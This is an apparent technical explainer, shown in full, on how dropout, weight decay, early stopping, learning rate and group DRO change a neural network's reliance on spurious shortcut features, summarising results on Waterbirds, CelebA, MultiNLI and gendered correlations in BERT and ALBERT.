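The approximation is poor when weights are large, so *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) analysed the exact penalty for logistic regression. The table applies the paper's formula to two features, each +1 or −1, with $q=0.5$.

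| Core weight | Spurious weight | Dropout penalty, features agree | Dropout penalty, features disagree | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.65 | 32 |

Dropout can encourage a model to add a spurious feature to a rule that already works. Suppose a model gives the bird, the core feature, a weight of 4. Giving the background, the spurious feature, a weight of 4 as well doubles the L2 penalty. But it roughly halves the dropout penalty on examples where the two features agree, because the background still gives the right answer when dropout removes the bird. The dropout penalty rises fivefold on examples where the features disagree, but if those are only 5% of the data, the average dropout penalty still falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

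The shortcut doesn't necessarily decide the predictions. Helmbold and Long proved that if all other weights are zero, the penalty on a single weight never exceeds $q\ln 2$, however large the weight becomes. In this example with 5% exceptions, a core feature that is always right can gain weight indefinitely. The spurious weight settles at about 1.47, which gives the correct 95% confidence when only the background survives dropout. The fully trained classifier is right on both groups, although its confidence still varies with the background.

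However, dropout can make a classifier rely on a spurious feature when no single input reveals the core feature. Helmbold and Long built a dataset where one feature is right 90% of the time. Each of the others is right only slightly more than half the time, but their majority is always correct, by one vote. With more than 125 features and $q=0.5$, the classifier that minimises the average loss under dropout is wrong at least 10% of the time, while a sufficiently weak L2 penalty gives a perfect classifier. This happens because hiding half the features at random often overturns a one-vote majority, but the 90% feature is just as accurate whenever it isn't hidden. If that feature is the background and the others are details of the bird, dropout makes the classifier rely on a shortcut that weak weight decay would avoid.

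They also built a dataset that favours dropout. One feature is almost always right but has very small values, and many larger features are only slightly better than chance. The classifier trained with dropout relies on the accurate feature. The one trained with an L2 penalty is wrong at least 30% of the time, because the accurate feature needs a larger weight than the penalty permits. The safer regulariser therefore depends on how the core and spurious features appear in the input.

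### Many copies of the same cue

The examples so far put each spurious feature in a single input, but a background covers thousands of pixels. Suppose $k$ inputs all carry the same signal. A total weight of $w$ on one of them contributes $w^2$ to the sum in the linear penalty. Spread equally over all $k$, it contributes

$$k\left(\frac{w}{k}\right)^2=\frac{w^2}{k}.$$

Dropout also rarely hides the whole cue. It drops all $k$ copies at once with probability $q^k$, which is about 1 in 1,000 for $q=0.5$ and $k=10$.

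The next table returns to linear regression with an exact core feature, a correlation of 0.9 and $q=0.5$, but varies the number of copies.

| Copies of core feature | Copies of spurious feature | Total core weight | Total spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.209 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.856 | 0.065 |

With ten copies of the background and one of the bird, the model puts three times as much weight on the background as on the bird, even though the bird always determines the label. When the numbers are reversed, the model almost stops relying on the background.

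Weight decay favours copies in the same way. One feature with $k$ times the variance has the same advantage as $k$ copies under an L2 penalty, while only the number of copies matters under dropout. This difference offers little protection in photographs, because a background that fills most of the frame has many copies and high variance.

### Features that require several inputs together

Dropout also works against a core feature that the network can recognise only by combining inputs. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) proved in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that dropping inputs at rate $q$ multiplies an effect that depends jointly on $k$ inputs by $(1-q)^k$. At $q=0.5$, an effect of one input keeps half its strength, while a joint effect of four inputs keeps a sixteenth. In their experiments, neither weight decay nor early stopping specifically targeted such interactions.

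In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the core feature depends on two inputs and the spurious feature on one. If training dropped each input independently with probability one half, the core feature would be readable in only a quarter of the presentations. The spurious feature would be the only evidence about the label in three eighths of them, and the core feature in one eighth. Dropout on the inputs would thus strengthen a preference for the shortcut that exists even without dropout.

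Lengerich and colleagues recommend dropout against spurious interactions, but by "spurious" they mean patterns that arise by chance. When they trained networks on pure noise, dropout shrank complex learned effects more than simple ones. Where the interactions were real, less dropout worked better. They added a class to a collection of newsgroup posts, and a post belonged to it only if its $k$ extra numbers were all above 0.5. The best drop rate was 0.375 with one extra number, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three.

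For hidden units, $k$ is the number of units that must act together in the layer where dropout is applied. If earlier layers represent the bird with one unit, dropout in a later layer does not put the bird at a disadvantage.

### What carries over to deep networks

The formulas for the weights are exact for linear models with dropout on the inputs. In a deep network, training also determines how many units carry a cue, so the network can learn its own copies of the cue. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, a 2018 paper on linear networks with one hidden layer, describes dropout's effect in terms of equalised networks, in which the product of the sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is the same for every hidden unit. For a fixed total, the sum of the squares of these products is smallest when they are equal, which is the same reason that copies reduce the dropout penalty in linear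 regression.

Helmbold and Long's 2016 paper proves that a deep ReLU network can keep its loss very low under dropout when many inputs carry the same information. The dataset has only two examples. In one, $K$ inputs and the label are all 1, and in the other everything is 0. The hidden units are arranged in groups so that exactly one unit per group is active whichever inputs survive. With wide enough layers and $q=0.5$, the average loss approaches $2^{-K}/2$, all of it from cases where all $K$ inputs are dropped at once. For 20 inputs, that is about 5 in 10 million. Dropout on the pixels of a uniform background would barely affect a network of this kind.

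The construction relies on negative weights, which let hidden inputs cancel one another's effects. Helmbold and Long proved that for more than 18 inputs and wide enough layers, every network that minimises the loss under dropout has at least one negative weight. They regard this as a form of co-adaptation, which dropout was meant to prevent. The effect was weaker in training. In 1,000 paired runs, the network trained with dropout had more negative weights than its counterpart in 584 and fewer in 338.

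Dropout's effect also depends on the network's width. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer as the width goes to infinity. They proved that dropout's penalty remains only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the width, which they consider impractically small. At larger learning rates, dropout amounts to updating a random subset of the units at each step. Masking barely changes the output because it is an average over so many units, so the network would not have to predict without the shortcut. The result assumes squared loss, bounded unit outputs and a particular scaling of the network, so it may not hold for a typical image classifier.

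Measurements on trained networks are compatible with copying but don't test it directly. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many distinct features a layer represents and found that dropout systematically lowered the number. They suggest that dropout limits capacity. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) found that with more dropout, smaller groups of units in a digit network contained the information needed for prediction. If copies of useful features displace less useful ones, a bird detector that helps only on rare exceptions could be lost. This is conjecture, since neither paper examined a spurious feature.

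### When dropout should help

Dropout is most likely to help when a network could use a weaker core feature but ignores it because the shortcut already fits most examples. As in the XOR model, an example that the shortcut already classifies with a margin of 3 has an influence of 0.047 on the weights, compared with 0.5 at a margin of 0.

If the shortcut depends on a single unit and $q=0.5$, dropout removes it half the time. The margin is then 0 and the influence returns to 0.5. The other half of the time, rescaling doubles the margin to 6 and the influence is 0.002. The average is 0.25, so the majority examples have about five times as much influence as they do without dropout, and training can use them to learn the core feature.

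But if ten units share the shortcut equally, some almost always survive dropout, and the average influence is only 0.067. These figures apply to one moment in training, before the core feature contributes anything. No theorem here proves that a deep network would then learn the core feature.

Dropout's other well-supported benefit is averaging out noise, but this does not help against a shortcut that the units share. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives exact equations for networks with one hidden layer that see new examples at every step. Each hidden unit learned some of the true signal plus some noise. Dropout weakened the units' alignment with the signal, but it also made their noise less similar, so more of it cancelled in the output. Without noise in the labels, the best drop rate was close to zero. The model has no spurious feature, but a background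 that matches the label 95% of the time would behave more like the signal than the noise, because every unit can learn it, so averaging would not cancel it. Shah and colleagues likewise found that averaging ten networks did not help when they all used the same shortcut.

Dropout is therefore most likely to help when the spurious feature is confined to one input or a few units and the network can recognise the core feature from many. This could be true of a table of medical data in which one column records the hospital, but it is much less likely in bird photos where the spurious feature is the water in the background.

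## What happened on shortcut benchmarks when weight decay or early stopping was strengthened?

In theory, stronger regularisation can either raise or lower a network's reliance on a spurious feature, so only experiments can show its effect on a particular dataset. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They took networks that had already learned general features from other data and trained them further on each benchmark. For images they used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and for text they used BERT.

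With default settings, every network fitted its training set almost perfectly. The default for ResNet-50 was an L2 penalty of 0.0001, and for BERT it was dropout with no L2 penalty. Sagawa and colleagues then tried two kinds of stronger regularisation. One was a much larger L2 penalty, of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping. They trained for a single pass through the photographs (one epoch), compared with 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and for three epochs on MultiNLI, compared with 20. The results for standard training were:

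| Data | Regularisation | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
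| MultiNLI | Default | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |

On Waterbirds, stronger weight decay and early stopping both greatly reduced worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, early stopping lowered it by 16 percentage points. The smaller fall under stronger weight decay, from 41.1% to 37.8%, could be chance, because the test set has only 180 blond men and the difference amounts to six photographs. On MultiNLI, early stopping made almost no difference, and an L2 penalty at seven strengths from 0.01 to 10 gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than the default model's.

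These failures barely showed in average accuracy. On CelebA, the strong penalty even raised average accuracy by a point, so someone tuning on ordinary validation data would have chosen it over the default.

"Early stopping" also meant very different amounts of training on different benchmarks. With batches of 128 photographs, one epoch of Waterbirds is only about 38 updates, while three epochs of MultiNLI, the usual length for BERT, are about 19,000. The 6.7% on Waterbirds therefore comes from a network that had barely begun to adapt to the task.

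Sagawa and colleagues also tuned standard training on the image datasets. They tried three weight decay strengths and chose the strength and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy was then 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, about 4 and 7 points higher than with the default settings.

### The same regularisers with group DRO

Group DRO, as mentioned earlier, minimises the loss of the worst group:

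$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and these weights add up to 1. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the group's current loss and $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to $q_g$. Groups with a high loss therefore gain influence. The method needs a group label for every training example, but none at test time.

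| Data | Regularisation | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Default | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
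| MultiNLI | Default | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With default regularisation, group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA and less than a point better on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is already close to optimal under both objectives. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as a general failure of group DRO without strong regularisation, but their Waterbirds result is an exception. Both networks fitted the Waterbirds training set perfectly, yet group DRO beat standard training by 17 points, so the two objectives can evidently still lead to different networks.

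With strong regularisation, group DRO did much better than standard training on every dataset. On Waterbirds, standard training scored 21.3% and group DRO scored 84.6% with the same L2 penalty.

### How the objective decides which group loses

Regularisation narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, even in the worst group, because training accuracy fell. Under standard training, the strong penalty cut the worst group's gap from 40 points to 14 on Waterbirds and from 59 points to 3 on CelebA. The Waterbirds network no longer memorised its 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and classified only 20 of them correctly.

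When a network can't fit every training example, the training objective determines which errors it makes. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so under standard training a network can get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Under group DRO, the same errors would make them the worst-performing group, and their weight in the loss would grow until the network improved on them.

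The one-weight model used earlier for rare patterns roughly indicates the size of this effect. Suppose a weight helps only on the exceptions, which account for a share $p$ of the training loss. With an L2 penalty of strength $\alpha$, training sets the weight to $p/(p+\alpha)$ of its ideal value. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $p=0.012$, that is about 11%. If group DRO raised the exceptions' share to one half, the weight would reach 83% of its ideal value.

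On Waterbirds, the strongly penalised group DRO network had an average training accuracy of 99.1%, compared with 97.6% for standard training. A network of the same size could therefore do well on every group despite the penalty, but standard training didn't find it. This means limited capacity alone doesn't explain why standard training sacrificed accuracy on some groups.

Some overfitting remained even with group DRO. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before choosing the worst group. With $C=2$, the best value on validation data, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps lowering the small group's loss after it has fallen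 to the level of the others. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

### The same pattern with other regularisers

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) states this explanation more generally, using a property called distributional generalisation. A training method has this property to within $\delta$ if every measurement with values between 0 and 1, averaged over many training runs, differs by at most $\delta$ between training examples and new ones. The measurement could be the overall error, or whether the network misclassifies an example from a particular group.

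A training method is stable if swapping one training example for another barely changes the probability of ending up with any given set of networks. A network trained this way provably cannot treat its training examples very differently from new ones, because any new example might have been in the training set instead. The same argument works for each group separately, including small ones.

Differential privacy, a technique meant to keep a model from revealing who was in its training data, guarantees this kind of stability. In practice, private training limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. It therefore works as a strong regulariser. Kulynych and colleagues combined it with two ways of choosing training examples from CelebA: drawing them as they occur, or drawing from every group equally often. For blond men, the accuracies were:

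| Training | Examples drawn | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As they occur | 99% | 42% |
| Ordinary | Equally from each group | 100% | 38% |
| Private | As they occur | 41% | 29% |
| Private | Equally from each group | 96% | 85% |

This matches the pattern Sagawa and colleagues found, with a different regulariser and a different correction for group size. Equal sampling alone lowered test accuracy by 4 points and private training alone lowered it by 13, but together they doubled it. In further runs on CelebA, stronger weight decay and shorter training also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group.

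The theorem is too weak to account for the numbers by itself. Privacy has a parameter $\epsilon$, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy, and the guaranteed bound on the gap is roughly

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}+1}.$$

The theoretical bound on the gap is 0.05 at $\epsilon=0.1$ but 0.76 at $\epsilon=2$, and many of the CelebA runs used $\epsilon$ between 2 and 12. The measured gaps were much smaller than this bound.

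Well-chosen regularisation can substantially improve the worst-group accuracy of standard training, at least on CelebA. Kulynych and colleagues ran standard training with four strengths of weight decay and chose the strength and the stopping point on validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 42% without regularisation or early stopping and 47.8% in a similar search by Sagawa and colleagues. Puli and colleagues later reported 72.8% for their best standard run.

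It is unclear why the two searches differed. The learning rate may have contributed, since Kulynych and colleagues used 0.001 and Sagawa and colleagues used 0.0001 or less on this dataset. Luck may have contributed too, because worst-group test accuracy fluctuated widely between epochs and the validation set has only 182 blond men. Adding group weights to the loss raised worst-group test accuracy from 73.0% to 89.0%, so regularisation alone had left much of the problem unsolved.

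### Refitting the last layer

A network with poor worst-group accuracy may have failed to learn the core feature, or it may have learned the feature and given it too little weight. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022 as deep feature reweighting, can distinguish between these explanations.

The method discards the network's final linear layer and keeps the rest fixed as a feature extractor. It computes the internal features of held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. It then trains a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict the label from the internal features. The researchers fit this regression ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights to make the result more stable.

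The refit doesn't take much data. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in each of its two smallest groups, so a balanced sample has at most 532 images. But the method needs group labels for those images.

Also in 2022, Izmailov and colleagues used this test to compare training methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after the refit.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
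|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.9% → 91.1% | 44.0% → 89.4% | 67.5% → 72.6% |
| Group DRO, full length | 68.5% → 88.2% | 66.3% → 90.4% | 70.1% → 71.8% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% → 89.9% | 90.6% → 91.1% | 73.5% → 73.3% |

After the refit, the three rows are within about three points of each other on every dataset, so the weakness of standard training was mainly in its last layer. Early stopping mattered for group DRO before the refit but made little difference afterwards, so it seems to have acted mainly on how the last layer weighted the features. The refit couldn't improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

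However, Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns in training. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer to a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and got 88.2%. The network had already learned to recognise birds from ImageNet, so any regulariser that left those features intact could appear to preserve the core feature. On CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of satellite images, training on the target data improved the core features more consistently.

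### Milder weight decay

Izmailov and colleagues also varied weight decay under standard training, using values from 0 to 0.01 on the image datasets. Before the refit, some decay generally helped. On CelebA, the network trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after it. As on Waterbirds, weight decay had made the last layer rely less on the spurious feature without improving the features available to it.

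The exception was the satellite image collection, where the network identifies the type of building or land use and the groups are world regions. Some weight decay seemed to help the network learn better core features on this dataset.

The MultiNLI experiments used much larger values. The last column shows how accurately a probe could tell from the network's features whether a sentence contained a negation word, in the group where the probe did worst.

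| Weight decay | Worst group before refit | Worst group after refit | Average accuracy | Negation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% |

As weight decay increased to 3, the spurious feature, negation, became easier to read from the network, while worst-group accuracy fell. At 10 and above, both negation and the information the task requires became harder to read. No setting removed negation while keeping the task information.

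These values are much larger than the 0.01 used for images, but their effect also depends on the learning rate, which was tiny. At each step, the optimiser, AdamW, shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. Over the five epochs of training, a weight that the data never changed would shrink to about 72% of its starting value with a decay of 1, 38% with a decay of 3, and 4% with a decay of 10. Strong decay therefore erases much of what BERT learned in pretraining. A BERT model that started from random weights behaved similarly. The negation probe reached 94.9% on it, but its worst-group accuracy was only 26.0% before the refit and 45.4% after it.

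### Why mild and strong penalties gave different results

The two sets of experiments used weight decay strengths that barely overlap, so the small benefit before the refit need not contradict the collapse in the 2019 experiments. The strongest decay that Izmailov and colleagues used on images was 0.01, while the strong penalties that Sagawa and colleagues used were 0.1 on CelebA and 1 on Waterbirds.

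At the strengths that Sagawa and colleagues chose, the network could no longer fit the minority examples and misclassified most of them. A mild penalty probably still lets the network fit them, and may only limit the weights on the spurious features. The 2019 search is consistent with this explanation. On CelebA it included a penalty of 0.01, which improved on the default by 7 points, similar to the 5 points that Izmailov and colleagues found. But mild decay doesn't reliably help, since it barely changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Truong and Truong's experiments.

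Izmailov and colleagues trained their networks with different strengths of weight decay for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA, far longer than the single epoch that counted as early stopping in 2019. They measured accuracy throughout training and found that, once the last layer was refit, worst-group accuracy was near its final level within five epochs of training. It then stayed roughly constant, even where accuracy with the original last layer was falling. So the core features are available early in training, and longer training does not damage them. Further training changes how the last layer uses them, and after one epoch of standard training that layer still relies mostly on the shortcut.

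In the 2019 comparison, strong penalties made training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on CelebA. The drop in worst-group accuracy therefore reflects both changes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Standard training and group DRO used the same settings, so comparing them avoids this problem.

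### Whether the spurious feature stays in the network

If regularisation and refitting mostly change the last layer, the spurious feature should still be present in earlier layers. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) looked for it in individual units of convolutional networks and vision transformers. Convolutional networks build features from small neighbouring patches of an image, while vision transformers can combine information from distant parts of the image at every layer.

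Each unit in the layer before the output has a spurious score, based on a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the unit. The score is the share of the heatmap's strongest region that lies on the spurious feature, averaged over 50 training images. A score of 0 means no overlap, and a score of 1 means the unit responds only to the spurious region.

Besides Waterbirds, the researchers used ISIC, a collection of skin photographs labelled benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign photographs contain a coloured patch, but none of the malignant training photographs do. The researchers pasted patches into malignant photographs for testing. The table shows the effect of last-layer retraining on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and on the transformer ViT-B/16.

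| Network | Data | Worst-group accuracy | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | ISIC | 37% → 71% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | ISIC | 16% → 76% | 0.23 → 0.26 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 20 to 60 points, but the scores barely changed. On ISIC, refitting ResNet-18's last layer set 80% of its weights to zero, yet the units it kept had about the same average score as the full set. The new layer improved accuracy by combining the units differently, and it still used many that responded to the patch.

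When Le and colleagues disconnected every ResNet-18 unit with a score above 0.7, worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose only from 37% to 40%. Many other units responded to the patch in some images and to the skin lesion in others. Cutting connections throughout the network raised worst-group accuracy to 73% and halved the average score to 0.18.

Core and spurious features also shared parts of the network. In another experiment, the researchers left the benign photographs with patches out of the data and removed the connections that the network didn't need for the remaining photographs. Its accuracy on malignant photographs then hardly depended on whether there was a patch (45% with one and 49% without), but accuracy without a patch had fallen from 57%. Some of the connections that carried information about the patch had apparently also helped the network recognise malignant lesions.

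The spurious score records where in the image a unit responds, so a unit that responds to the bird could still carry some information about the background. The transformer's low scores may only mean that its units respond to wide areas of the image. Le and colleagues kept weight decay fixed at 0.0001, so their results concern refitting and pruning and do not show how stronger decay would have affected the units.

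Izmailov and colleagues used probes to measure how well spurious features could be predicted from a network's features under standard training. On Waterbirds, the probes predicted the background from ResNet-50's features with about 91% worst-group accuracy, and training the networks on the dataset did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict in many networks during training, so spurious features can fade somewhat without any special method.

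### Learning rate against the usual regularisers

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. It is not usually counted as a regulariser, but it may affect reliance on shortcuts as much as weight decay does. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues compared the learning rate with L1 and L2 penalties, batch size and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. They also included focal loss, which gives harder examples more influence, and sharpness-aware training, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

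The experiments used three datasets with ten classes, in which the core feature always determines the label. In this version of Colored MNIST, the spurious feature is the digit's colour. Double MNIST shows two digits side by side, and the spurious feature is the brighter digit on the right. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a digit with a photograph, and the digit is the spurious feature. The spurious feature disagrees with the label in 2.5% of the training examples in the first two datasets and in 10% in the third. In the test data, it carries no information about the label.

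The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy that ResNet-18 reached as the researchers varied one setting at a time.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 86.8–97.1% | 24.2–47.1% |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 87.6–95.9% | 24.7–46.1% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
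| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 85.6–95.7% | 25.9–46.4% |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 85.0–95.9% | 25.9–40.4% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 68.7–91.0% | 85.7–95.8% | 26.3–34.1% |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 96.7–97.8% | 46.9–48.3% |

Tuning the learning rate gave the highest accuracy of any single setting on two of the three datasets. On Double MNIST, tuning the L2 penalty or the batch size did slightly better. The differences between the best settings were small, and the best L2 penalty came within three points of the best learning rate on every dataset. Combining a high learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the highest accuracy on all three.

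These are among the most favourable results for weight decay on any shortcut benchmark. The choice of L2 penalty alone changed accuracy by 18 points on Colored MNIST and by 23 on MNIST-CIFAR. But the highest figures are for the settings that did best on test data that lacked the spurious correlation, and tuning on ordinary validation data might not select those settings. Even the best accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR was below 50%.

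### Why a large learning rate might help

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates increase the loss on exceptions that the network gets wrong. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, so it gets the majority examples right and the exceptions wrong. Large steps quickly make the weights and outputs larger in magnitude, which makes all its predictions more confident. The loss on a correct prediction then falls towards zero, while the loss on a wrong one keeps growing.

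For two classes, suppose the margin is $k$ on every majority example and $-k$ on every exception. The logistic losses are $\ln(1+e^{-k})$ and $\ln(1+e^{k})$. If 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, they account for 10% of the total loss at $k=1$, 62% at $k=3$ and 95% at $k=5$. As $k$ grows, the exceptions come to dominate the updates, much as if they carried extra weight. With a small learning rate, the outputs grow more slowly, so the network has time to memorise the exceptions while keeping the shortcut.

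The evidence for this is a positive correlation, across learning rates, between test accuracy and the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training. An experiment with ResNet-18 also suggests that the early stage of training matters most, since lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps kept nearly all of the benefit.

Puli and colleagues had suggested a different explanation in 2023, that large learning rates stop margins from growing and so keep them more equal across groups. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by dividing the average loss on majority examples by the average loss on exceptions, which would give 1 if the losses were equal. On Double MNIST, the ratio was 0.0095 with a low learning rate and 0.0000074 with a high one, so the high learning rate made the losses less equal. On their Colored MNIST, the ratio was nearly the same at both learning rates.

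Weight decay is also hard to reconcile with the newer explanation. It keeps weights and outputs small, which should make wrong predictions less confident and give the exceptions less influence. Yet an L2 penalty reduced reliance on the shortcut, and combining it with a high learning rate reduced it further. The penalty probably works in some other way, perhaps by making the exceptions harder to memorise.

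The effect was also smaller on natural photographs. On CelebA, a vision transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2% as the learning rate changed, far below what group DRO or last-layer retraining achieved with other networks. The comparison of regularisers used only the three constructed datasets and did not include dropout.

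## What have experiments with dropout found?

Most tests of whether dropout reduces unwanted correlations have used language models. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the most favourable result in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, a study of associations between gender and profession in BERT and a related model, ALBERT.

Such an association can act as a shortcut. In "The nurse told the patient that his shift was ending", the word "his" refers to the nurse, because nurses work shifts. A model that relies on most nurses being women might pick the patient instead. The core feature is the meaning of the sentence, and the spurious feature is the match between the pronoun and the profession's usual gender.

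### Four measures of gendered correlations

Coreference is the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. Webster and colleagues measured how likely the model was to link "she" to each profession, then correlated those likelihoods with the share of women in each profession in US labour statistics. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero.

In the sentence-similarity task, the model scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The researchers compared "A nurse is walking" first with "A man is walking" and then with "A woman is walking". They did this with 276 templates and correlated the difference between the two scores with the share of women in the profession. Only the gendered word changes between the two comparisons, so this comes close to directly measuring how much the model relies on the association between gender and profession.

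In the biography task, the model predicts people's professions from biographies on the web. For each profession, the researchers calculated the gap between how often the model predicted it correctly for women and for men. They fitted a line relating this gap to the share of women in the profession, and used the slope as the measure.

The remaining measure, DisCo, tests the model before any training on a particular task. The model fills the gap in sentence templates such as "Maria studied [blank] at college". The researchers counted the words it supplied significantly more often for one gender and averaged the count over the templates. One version of the test uses first names and the other uses nouns such as "the poetess". When they assigned the names and nouns to random groups instead of genders, the average was 0.0 or 0.1.

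### Results for BERT and ALBERT

By default, BERT drops 10% of its hidden units and 10% of its attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the other words in the sentence. Webster and colleagues hypothesised that disrupting attention more often would weaken associations between words. They started with the public version of BERT Large, which had already been trained for a million steps, and trained it for another 100,000 on a sample of English Wikipedia. They tried dropout rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. Dropping 20% of hidden units and 15% of attention weights produced the lowest correlations.

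ALBERT Large is much smaller and has no dropout by default. The researchers tried rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and 5% worked best.

They also tested counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which swaps gendered words in the training text. For example, a sentence about a man who founded a church also appears with a woman as the founder. Lower values are better in the first five rows of the table, and higher values are better in the last three.

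| Measure | BERT | BERT, more dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Similarity correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biography slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DisCo, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
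| Coreference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Similarity accuracy | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Biography accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Increasing dropout in BERT lowered both correlations and nearly eliminated the gendered word choices. It did not change the biography slope, although Webster and colleagues advise against relying heavily on that measure because they found errors in the dataset's automatically generated labels. Coreference accuracy fell by five points.

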